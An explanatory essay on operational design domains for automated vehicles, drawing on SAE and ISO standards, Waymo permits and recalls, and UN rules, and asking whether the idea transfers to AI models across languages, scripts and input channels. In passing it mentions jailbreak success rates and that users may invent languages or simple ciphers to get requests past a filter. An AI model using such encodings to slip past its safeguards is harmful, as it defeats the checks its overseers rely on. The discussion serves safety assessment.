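# Operational design domains for vehicles and for AI: where the analogy fails for languages and input types

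## What a vehicle's operational design domain is

An operational design domain, or design domain for short, is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as places, kinds of road, speeds, weather or hours of the day. A company may be able to show that its car drives safely on certain streets in certain weather even if it cannot show that the car drives safely everywhere. A regulator can then permit the car to drive only in those conditions. Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same approach to general-purpose AI models, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with languages and forms of input in place of streets and weather. Whether the approach suits AI depends on the assumptions behind its use for vehicles.

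The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Manufacturers may add other conditions. SAE, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, first issued J3016 in 2014 and revised it in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

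A feature has only one design domain, however many variables define it, and the vehicle is inside that domain only when every condition is met. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle built to run only on a particular military base, only in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. After dark, that vehicle is outside its domain even if it is on the base and driving at 20 miles an hour.

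J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer sets the limits of a vehicle's operational design domain, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with engineering, such as revenue potential and risk management, which SAE International mentions. So a car may be able to drive on some streets that its manufacturer has left outside its domain.

### One robotaxi service

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is an example of a written domain. For the company's robotaxis in California, it lists freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all rain and fog. The only weather exception is that the cars may not run without a driver when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The other main limit within California is the area marked on the map.

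Waymo also sets narrower limits within its operational design domain, and these can change. It may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, and it may temporarily shrink the area they serve. A car that meets conditions outside the current limits must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which is roughly a safe stop.

The domain was much narrower a few years ago. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2021) gave Waymo a permit to charge for rides in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour, including in rain and light fog. The same day, it gave Waymo's rival Cruise a permit for designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, including in light rain and light fog. A few months later, the California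 Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, still did not allow either company to operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that by March 2025 Waymo had approval to drive in all rain and fog and at all speeds. In the same table, Mercedes-Benz had approval for daytime driving on certain freeways and highways at 40 miles an hour, excluding heavy fog, heavy smoke and snowstorms. In November 2025 the department extended Waymo's approved area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Even with permission, Waymo completes a validation process before it runs driverless cars in any new environment, though it describes its technology as highly transferable.

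The design domain therefore has a legal use as well as an engineering one. A company applying for a California deployment permit must identify its design domain and describe the commonly occurring conditions in which its vehicles could not operate.

### Levels of automation

J3016 is best known for its six levels of driving automation, which sort systems by who drives and who takes over when the system cannot continue. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering, speed or both, and the person supervises throughout. A Level 3 system does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles the situations where it cannot continue, so everyone on board can be a passenger. One of SAE International's Level 4 examples is a driverless ride-hailing vehicle that stays inside a mapped area.

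Only Levels 1 to 4 have design domains. Level 0 has none because there is no automation to limit, and Level 5 has none because its scope is unlimited. Under J3016, this means a Level 5 system can operate on the road anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive a conventional car. Even a Level 5 car would have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would.

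A vehicle's automation level is hard to interpret without its domain. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, and they count as Level 4, but a Level 3 system that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is harder to build. SAE International therefore pairs a level with a domain and calls the combination a "usage specification".

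### The conditions a vehicle actually meets

The design domain describes a system. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions in which people expect the system to operate, whether or not its makers designed it for all of them. In a city that gets snow for two weeks every winter, snow is part of the target operational domain. If a robotaxi's design domain excludes snow, somebody has to plan for those two weeks, for instance by keeping the fleet in the depot.

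A vehicle's design can also cover more than the vehicle will encounter. A car that can handle snow has capability it doesn't need in a city that never gets any. ISO is concerned with the opposite case, where the real world includes conditions the design doesn't cover. It acknowledges that some of this gap will always remain, because in practice no definition of a design domain covers everything that occurs on real roads. ISO therefore asks for an objective boundary and a mechanism in the vehicle that responds when the vehicle crosses it.

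Much of the standard is a classification that helps developers define the limits of an operational design domain. Its three top-level categories, each with subcategories, are scenery (whatever stays in place, such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. A developer whose system can handle only light rain, under 2.5 millimeters an hour, has to state the limit that specifically. Conditions can depend on one another, so a system might have a top speed of 70 kilometers an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. A developer who names a broad category accepts everything the standard places under it, so listing "rainfall" without a limit includes downpours. Language plays a small part, since ISO lets developers classify road signs by the language of their text.

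The classification also serves as a plan for testing. ISO wants developers to test a system inside its domain, across the boundary and outside the domain, where the right behavior may be to reject an attempt to switch it on.

### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

A domain exit occurs when conditions no longer fall inside the design domain, though brief disturbances do not always count. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps operating by using other information, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

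Fallback is the response to a domain exit or to a failure that keeps the system from driving reliably. J3016 treats it as a different function from driving, and a system that can do all the driving may be unable to do the fallback. At Level 3 the person does it, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after warning them. At Level 4 the system has to be able to do it alone.

If nobody resumes driving, the aim of fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In SAE International's example, a driverless vehicle in a city center develops a fault, turns on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

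J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure and the circumstances. A writer at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society objects that this can make the definition circular. In the writer's example, a car hits a deer, loses critical sensors, and stops in a live traffic lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Under J3016, that stop may qualify as a minimal risk condition. The writer argues that if the condition is whatever state a given system can manage, every system that reliably stops somewhere achieves it, and the line between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears.

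He proposes separating the "attainable" condition, the best this system can do at this moment, from the "expected" condition, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but ignores weaknesses in the driving system. A broken driveshaft in heavy traffic would excuse a stop in the lane, but the deer strike would not, because the car could still have rolled to the shoulder if its driving system had been able to see. That holds even if stopping in the lane was the least bad choice. The distinction is useful because it keeps a developer from lowering the standard for a safe stop by building a worse system.

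### The safety case and the miles behind it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The design domain supplies the environment, and ISO regards the definition of the domain as an essential contribution to the case. For cars, Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, a piece of guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, asks a developer to show three things:

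- that the vehicle will operate safely on its own within the defined conditions;
- that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold;
- that it then achieves a safe state, by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition.

The limits come from what the vehicle can perceive and do. Low sun may blind a camera, and water or ice lengthens the stopping distance. If a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the original conditions, Hawkins advises that further restrictions may be needed. For example, a company with weak evidence for night driving can exclude it and keep the rest of its safety argument.

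Much of the evidence comes from driving, so it depends on exposure, which is how often a system meets a given condition in use. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles in some condition without a serious failure, and such failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability of seeing none is e^(−*rn*), which is 5 percent when *rn* ≈ 3, so the operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

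Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a failure, 10,000 of them in heavy rain. The operator can claim less than one failure in about 333,000 miles overall. Only the 10,000 rainy miles count toward a claim about heavy rain, so there the operator can claim only less than one failure in about 3,300 miles. If the fleet never drove in snow, the million miles support no claim about snow.

The overall failure rate is also an average that depends on the mix of driving conditions. It is the sum of *p* × *r* over all conditions, where *p* is the share of miles driven in a condition and *r* is the failure rate there. Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on dry roads and once in 10,000 in heavy rain. If 1 percent of its miles are in heavy rain and the rest are dry, it fails about once in 500,000 miles. If heavy rain accounts for 20 percent, the same car fails about once in 48,000. A mileage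 record is therefore evidence about the conditions in which the fleet collected it, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. By stating the domain, a company tells everyone which conditions those were meant to be.

Hawkins likewise uses the domain to choose test environments and to check whether datasets cover the conditions they should. He also reproduces a list by the safety researchers Koopman and Fratrik, who want a domain description to include the expected distribution of things that are rare but in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Developers can build these into simulations and test scenarios without waiting to encounter them on the road, and ISO expects developers to derive their scenarios from the domain definition.

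### What the concept assumes

Applying these ideas to AI models requires a few more terms. A modality, or channel, is the form in which input reaches a model: typed text, an image, audio, a file, or the output of a tool the model uses. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari, and some languages use more than one. Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages in one message or sentence. A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request, usually because its developer trained it not to help with something harmful. A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as harmful.

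On the road, the design domain works as well as it does because of five assumptions, which the standards mostly leave unstated:

1. **Engineers can list the conditions.** No list is complete, as ISO concedes, but roads, rainfall and light are things that people know how to name and measure.
2. **The system can detect an exit.** A car can compare its position with a map and the state of the road with a stated limit, and act on the difference.
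3. **Nobody chooses the conditions to cause failure.** Fog forms for reasons that have nothing to do with the car, so past exposure is a fair guide to future exposure.
4. **The system is of little use outside its domain.** A passenger cannot book a robotaxi to a street beyond the edge of its map, and so hardly anyone comes to depend on it there.
5. **The system can stop safely.** A car parked on the shoulder with its flashers on is usually less dangerous than one that drives on in conditions its makers never planned for.

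## Proposals to give AI models a design domain, and what it would have to list

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending the design domain from cars to AI systems in general, including general-purpose models. A preprint version followed in June 2026. She objects that most auditors examine a model's general properties without asking where people will use it. A model that accepts almost any request has a huge number of uses, each with its own risks, and she considers assessing its safety "intractable" unless someone first defines its operating envelope.

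With an envelope, the people who deploy a model would also know when it might stop behaving as intended. Khlaaf gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in a storm.

Khlaaf then compares AI models with aircraft. A regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, a process called type certification. No regulator has a standard procedure for approving a generic vehicle for every purpose. She concludes that evaluators can assess a general model for one task without first working out how to test it on all conceivable tasks. A hospital and a law firm that use the same model would each need their own assessment, even where they face the same risk, because the source of the harm and its consequences can differ.

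This comparison suits a company that builds a product on a model and knows what the product is for, but it suits a public chatbot less well because each user decides what to do with it.

### Khlaaf's five categories

The existing vehicle taxonomies list things like roads and weather, so Khlaaf drew up a new one for AI. It has five top-level categories:

- **Application or domain:** the field of use. Her 17 examples include human health, law, conservation and marketing.
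- **Users and agents:** everyone with a part in the system, such as end users, the people whose data trained it, data labelers and human overseers.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which a hazard or attack arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the input data, the model itself or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as age, race, disability and religion, on which the system might treat people unfairly.
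- **Assets:** what the organization could lose, including data, computing power, money and staff.

An assessor picks an application and checks every category and subcategory for hazards that arise from their combinations. Each hazard gets a row in a table, with ratings for how severe it would be and how often it might happen. The assessor then proposes ways to reduce the risk, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Khlaaf's example rows concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She regards how to estimate the frequencies as an open research problem.

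Language appears once in this taxonomy, as one of 19 protected characteristics. There it describes a person whom the system might harm, whereas rain, in a vehicle's design domain, describes the circumstances in which the system has to work. A person's language can differ from the language the model has to handle. A Tamil speaker may write to a chatbot in English, and an English speaker may paste in a Tamil letter to find out what it says.

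Input channels fall under "vector", as input data, sensors or parts of the interface. That category helps an assessor locate a hazard, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the model works as well on speech as on typed text.

An assessor can still record an operating condition in the table's free-text "trigger event" column. In the skin-cancer row, the trigger is the use of the classifier on non-white skin. For a medical chatbot, an assessor could write "patient types Hindi in Latin letters", but would have to think of this without the kind of prompt that the five categories provide. Khlaaf encourages deployers to add their own categories, so one for languages and channels would fit her proposal, though deciding what to put in it is difficult.

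### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, approach the same problem from traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in its place of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* calls this practice "downstream" safety. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people. In a factory, the most important precaution for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. Developers of the most advanced general models mostly practise "upstream" safety. They assess what a model can do, such as help someone build a bomb, largely without reference to a particular application. Their main tools are evaluations, including benchmarks and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model fail.

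ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, includes the "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyze independently of its use. McDermid and colleagues compare this to upstream evaluations of AI, and have found such analysis difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors for the rear wheels only. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was more complex than analyzing one actual design.

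The motor had only a few possible arrangements, but a developer that sells access to a general model has as many arrangements as it has customers, and each customer's users may write in any language.

Traditional engineering may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations, while tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) report success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues say this gap looks enormous, but that whether it really is depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

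They also point out that people often use a general model directly, with no specialized product in between. Nobody then carries out a downstream assessment, and they suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on these uses. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft is weakest here, since people don't apply for approval before asking a chatbot to explain a lease. A developer could still state which languages and channels its model supports, because it can test how well the model reads Swahili or recognizes speech without knowing what people will use it for.

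The York group suggests connecting the two kinds of safety by taking a general weakness of AI models and asking how it would show up in a particular setting. One weakness is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in training. The group asks whether moving from French to German roads would make a self-driving car unsafe, and whether moving from the United States to the United Kingdom would. One could similarly ask whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice when a patient switches from Hindi in its usual script to Hindi in Latin letters.

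They would also adapt HAZOP, a method from the process industries in which engineers use standard prompts such as "omission", "commission" and "other than" to imagine what could go wrong. For a model, an omission might be a missing refusal in one language, a commission might be a refusal of a harmless question in another, and "other than" might be a reply in the wrong language. These prompts help engineers find kinds of failure, but engineers would still need a list of languages and channels to check.

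### Agents and recorded data

Several proposals from 2026 include a design domain in the safety argument for AI agents, systems in which a model plans and then acts through tools or machines. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the domain as a certified subset of the world states an agent could reach. The domain's five dimensions are the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on who may authorize what, and social norms such as privacy.

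The running example is a care robot. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. A corridor is poorly lit, but it stays inside the domain as long as the robot keeps below a set speed.

The five dimensions do not include the language of the caregiver's instruction or whether the caregiver speaks or types it. A separate layer checks the robot's plan against the instruction, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes its surroundings. That layer assumes the request is authorized. A robot could therefore be inside its domain in every room while carrying out an instruction that its model interpreted incorrectly.

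In their mathematics, if the guarantees of the system's three layers hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. If each probability is 0.99, that minimum is 0.97. If the layer that checks instructions reaches only 0.80 in a language the model handles badly, the minimum falls to 0.78, although nothing in the care home has changed. Bensalem and colleagues note that strengthening one layer cannot make up for a gap in another. Finding such a gap would require measuring the instruction layer separately in each language, because an average over all instructions could hide it.

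Proposals for narrower settings have similar lists. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) recommends that AI agents helping to run transport systems have an envelope that specifies the area, traffic, weather, sensing requirements, permitted actions, model and tool versions, human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that a safety argument for a military agent could begin with a bounded mission and a bounded range of behavior. The transport list does not mention the language of instructions, which may matter little in a control room where everyone works in one or two languages but would matter much more for a service open to the public.

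In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center derive the domain from data, without asking experts to write it down. They turn each recorded situation into an anchor point. Each anchor gives a new situation a closeness score between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ), where *α*ᵢ is the score from anchor *i*. Two scores of 0.6 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The situation counts as inside the domain if the combined score reaches a threshold.

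A test of this method used recorded data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, with 622,110 anchors for the system's vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99 percent of the test situations that the method placed inside the domain were inside it. But the method recognized only 59 percent of the situations inside the domain for the vertical part and 46 percent for the horizontal part, because the recordings contained no data from large parts of the domain.

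Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a domain shows where data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. Applied to chat logs, the method would include a widely used language that the model handles badly and leave out a rarely used one that it handles well. The method also needs conditions that engineers can express as numbers with distances between them, such as speed or altitude, and languages have no natural coordinates. A neural network could turn text into numbers, but it would need its own safety evidence. Christensen and colleagues exclude learned detectors from their method for a similar reason, because such a detector would need its own design domain.

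### From road conditions to languages and channels

The road standards at least show what a list for AI might contain. AVSC, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, begins its guidance on describing a design domain with the network of roads or routes, and then offers vocabulary under seven headings. Most of these have a plausible counterpart for a model:

| Road condition | Closest counterpart for an AI model |
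|---|---|
| Road or route network | Language |
| Road surface | Script and spelling |
| Roadway infrastructure | Channel: typed text, image, audio, file or tool output |
| Weather | Signal quality, such as noise on a call or blur in a photo |
| Road users | Speakers, with their dialects and accents |
| Moving objects at the roadside | Other material that arrives with a request, such as a quoted email |
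| Connectivity | Tools and outside data on which the model relies |
| Operational constraints | Limits that the developer sets, such as message length |

Some of these are easy to specify. Signal quality has units, such as decibels for noise and pixels for images. The list of channels is short because the developer builds them, and a model receives no audio until someone connects a microphone or accepts sound files. The contents of a channel are harder to specify, since a single file may contain typed text, a scanned letter and a handwritten note in the margin. The rows for language, script and speakers are the hardest to specify.

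### Cases that resist listing

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters instead of its usual script, Devanagari. The spelling varies, so the word for "no" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*. A model reads text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and the two scripts produce different tokens. Good results in Devanagari therefore don't show how well the model handles the Latin version. Under ISO's rule on broad categories, an entry that just says "Hindi" would cover both. The developer can easily fix this by testing the two forms and listing them separately.

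Dialects are harder to separate. Modern Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic differ enough that a developer should test both, but many neighboring dialects blend into one another, so the developer has to choose where to divide them. Rain also varies by degree, but a developer can set a limit in millimeters an hour, whereas dialects differ in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, with no single scale for a limit.

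Accented speech raises the same problem in audio. A developer can recruit speakers from many places, but a label such as "Indian English" covers people who sound very different, and one person may speak differently to a colleague than to a cousin. Khlaaf's table includes national origin among its protected characteristics, which gives an assessor who works through it a reason to ask who will have trouble being understood.

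Code-mixing does not fit a list of separate languages. Someone in Delhi might write "Meeting ke baad report bhej dena", which means "Send the report after the meeting". All the words come from English or Hindi, but the sentence is neither English nor ordinary Hindi. A vehicle's conditions must all hold at once, whereas the languages on a list are alternatives, and a mixed sentence matches neither entry. The developer could add "Hindi mixed with English" as a separate entry, but people mix languages in different proportions, and some mix three.

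Text inside an image combines two rows of the table. Suppose a traveler photographs a Thai medicine label and types in English, "How many of these can I take?" The developer may have tested typed Thai and photographs of English signs, but neither test covers Thai in a photograph. A vehicle's top speed limit can depend on whether it is raining. A developer could similarly make one limit depend on another and state which scripts its model can read in images, but the list would need another entry for each combination.

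The last case is a language that a user invents during the conversation. The user might explain that *blick* means "buy", *tor* means "sell", verbs go at the end and a doubled vowel marks the past tense, then continue in that language. A capable model can often follow, at least while the vocabulary stays small. The developer could not have listed this language, because it did not exist until the user typed the rules. People may do this as a game, for privacy or to get a request past a filter. Even a simple cipher that substitutes one letter for another allows about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements of the English alphabet.

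A developer that tried to exclude invented languages as a class would have to say where ordinary conversation ends and a new language begins. People constantly introduce abbreviations, nicknames, product codes and game rules, and a model that could not follow them would be much less useful.

### A small count

Even without invented languages, the list would be long. A developer might support 40 languages, 20 of them written in a script other than Latin. If people also type those 20 in Latin letters, there are 60 written forms. Typed text, images, files and tool output can each contain all 60, and audio can contain the 40 spoken languages. That makes 4 × 60 + 40 = 280 conditions, before counting dialects, accents or mixtures.

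By the same rule as for road miles, testers need about 3,000 replies without a failure in each condition to support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 replies. For 280 conditions, that comes to 840,000 replies. If a reviewer who reads the language takes a minute over each, the work takes 14,000 hours, or about seven years for one full-time person, which a large company could afford.

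Mixtures require much more testing. Forty languages form 780 pairs, which adds 3,900 conditions across the five channels even if the developer ignores scripts and proportions. If a request can come in any of the 280 conditions and include material in any of them, there are 280 × 280 = 78,400 combinations. Testing them all would take about 235 million replies and nearly 2,000 years of one reviewer's time. Khlaaf also wants a separate assessment for each application, and 17 fields of use would raise the number of combinations to more than 1.3 million. Automated graders would save time, but the developer would first have to check that they work in each language.

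Road conditions also combine in too many ways for anyone to test a car at every combination of speed, rainfall, light and road type. Engineers can use physics to fill some of the gaps. Stopping distance changes fairly smoothly with the amount of water on the road, so tests in light and heavy rain are informative about moderate rain. There is no similar scale on which Tamil falls midway between two other languages. A model's skill may carry over between related languages or languages that share a script, but a developer has to test how far it does.

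A developer can instead draw 3,000 conversations at random from real use and, if none goes wrong, make a claim about the overall failure rate without listing anything. As with road miles, the result depends on the mix of cases, so the sample has to match real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which the same image classifier scores 94 percent on a test set that is mostly cats and 86 percent on one that is mostly dogs. Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to each condition in the design domain.

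A random sample of conversations includes conditions in roughly the right proportions without the developer having to list them, at least for the period in which the sample was collected. But it contains few examples of rare conditions. A language that accounts for a thousandth of all conversations would supply about three of the 3,000, too few to support telling its speakers that the model is safe for them. To support that claim, the developer has to name the language and test it separately, so it still needs a list.

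### Road lists are incomplete too

Incomplete lists are normal in vehicle safety. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik published a long list of factors for testing self-driving cars in 2019 and warned that any such list is "unlikely to be complete". Their objects include street dining, funeral processions, draft animals and endangered species. Their events include people reserving parking spaces with chairs, civilians directing traffic and attempted carjackings. Koopman posted excerpts on his blog and asked readers whether anything was missing.

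Others have found further gaps in the lists used for road vehicles. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, existing definitions are often too ambiguous to check whether a dataset covers them. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that an operating domain depends on people's understanding of what varies and what the system's limits are. Engineers can put cars on the road with lists like these, so an incomplete list of languages is no reason to give up on a design domain for AI.

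This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete list. But a car has some protection against things its makers forgot to list. If its sensors detect a draft animal in the way, it can brake without identifying it. A model has no equivalent protection against a message it cannot read, because whether a message is dangerous depends on its meaning.

Users can also create new conditions, which is a larger difference. A user can invent a language in a private conversation in less than a minute, and a developer that adds it to its list afterward may have covered only that conversation. New kinds of vehicles also appear on roads, but they usually spread in public over months or years and then remain, so engineers can study them. A robotaxi company that overlooked electric scooters can add them to its list, and the addition will be useful for years. People also improvise signals on the road,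 as when a bystander waves cars past an accident, but these mostly concern a few actions, such as stopping, going and turning.

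## Can the system tell that it has left its domain?

Even a complete list of conditions would be of little use to a system that could not tell when they stopped holding. A car can easily check limits such as "daytime only" or "inside the service area" by reading a clock and comparing its position with a map. Flood water, lane closures and faded markings are harder to detect because the car has to recognize them from sensor data, often at speed.

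### What the UN rules require

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum of vehicle regulators adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries can write one version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into their own law, while the other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. That was too early for Regulation No. 185, because on July 30 the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties do.

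According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, the January 2026 draft requires manufacturers to describe the design domain, including geographic limits, kinds of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving. It must also indicate immediately whether a user's attempt to switch on a feature succeeded.

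The draft sets no numerical performance requirements, so it has no minimum rate at which a car must recognize a flooded road or any other limit of its domain. The manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the system is good enough, then monitor its vehicles in service. A co-chair of the drafting group told regulators in March that the rules rely on these methods more than on strict pass/fail tests. His remarks appear in a session report on *ADS* (2026), a page of GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

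Under the general standard, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver. This broadly covers flooded roads, since a competent driver stops before water that is too deep to cross.

Some questions about domain exits are still open. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British working paper from September 2026 lists domain exits among the reasons for a car to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for something close to the minimal risk condition. The paper also gives three options for what a car with no human fallback should record after an exit. The work list for the next phase, which may run until January 2029, includes how manufacturers should describe a design domain.

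### Detecting, classifying and acting

To recognize and respond to a domain exit, a system must take three steps. It first detects a condition, such as water on the road, through its sensors and software. It then classifies that condition as inside or outside the domain. Finally, it acts, perhaps by refusing to start, slowing down or stopping.

Suppose a car's domain allows rain up to 2.5 millimeters an hour. The car measures 4 millimeters (detection), compares this with the limit (classification) and pulls over (action). A broken rain sensor, a badly written limit or a faulty response could leave the car driving in rain it should have stopped for, and each would need a different repair.

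Two recalls of Waymo's robotaxis in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell which step failed.

### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour, where the water was too deep to cross. The car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at a lower speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, and it recalled 3,791 driving systems.

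The car detected the water, but whether it classified the water correctly is harder to judge, because it identified the water only as potentially impassable. The software may have underestimated the danger, or it may have assessed the danger correctly and then followed a rule that treated slowing down as enough. In either case, a sensor better at detecting water might not have stopped the car.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to narrow the approved scope of operation, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This first remedy did not change how the cars handle water. When Waymo filed the report on May 6, it was still developing a final remedy.

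This interim remedy moved much of the checking from the car to the company. If Waymo keeps its cars away from a low-lying road when heavy rain is likely, the cars don't have to judge how deep the water is there.

Strictly speaking, the car may not have left its domain. Waymo had to add the exclusion afterward, and its published domain for California covers all rain. A car can recognize that it has left its domain only if someone has defined the boundary, so the missing exclusion partly explains why the car failed to stop.

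### The closed freeway

The other recall concerns freeway construction and covers 3,871 driving systems. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars in Phoenix had failed to recognize signs closing a freeway ramp and had driven past them into construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures.

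On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to issue a recall.

The Phoenix incidents were failures of detection, at least as Waymo described them. The Bay Area incidents are less clear, because Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Only the second explanation is a failure of detection. A car that recognizes the zone and drives into it anyway to avoid something else has failed at action. Waymo still gave both explanations in its June 17 report, a month after the incidents.

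One part of the planned software update keeps cars from entering construction zones, and another detects when a car is already inside one, in case it missed the signs.

These reports show that even a company with thousands of driverless systems and years of experience can't assume its cars will detect when they have left their domain. They don't show how often the cars get such situations right, because they give no mileage and a car that stops correctly at a flooded road doesn't cause a recall.

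### Deciding what counts as outside

Deciding whether conditions fall inside a domain can be difficult even for people with plenty of time. Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, in *ODD-diLLMma*, compared the published domains of ten commercial driving systems. GMC's Super Cruise excluded "rain", while the systems from comma.ai, a company whose software steers ordinary cars, excluded "heavy rain". Tesla used "heavy rain" for most of its features and "rain" for one of them. A drizzle could be outside one domain and inside another, and companies might draw the line between rain and heavy rain differently.

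The researchers then checked 1,500 images by hand against the 11 conditions in the domain of openpilot, comma.ai's software. They labeled the images separately, met to discuss their disagreements, wrote rules to settle them and labeled everything again. Even then, a hiking trail counted as inside the domain because nothing in the written definition excluded it, although nobody can have meant to include it.

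In samples from two of comma.ai's own datasets, 46 percent and 42 percent of the images fell outside the domain. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because half of each sample consisted of images on which the steering outputs of three versions of the software differed by more than 45 degrees. Such images made up only about 2 percent of the full data.

Among the images where the versions' steering differed widely, 31 percent and 26 percent were inside the domain. Among those where the versions agreed to within a degree, 24 percent and 11 percent were outside it. A perfect check for domain exits would therefore have missed many of the likely failures and stopped the software in many places where its steering was consistent.

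Some engineers hope that newer AI models can help with detection. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested models that take images and text as "sensors" for the domain. An engineer could add a condition by describing it in words, without training a new detector. Their test set covers 232 conditions, from road markings to hail, with ten images of each. The images are mostly from daytime and show their condition unambiguously.

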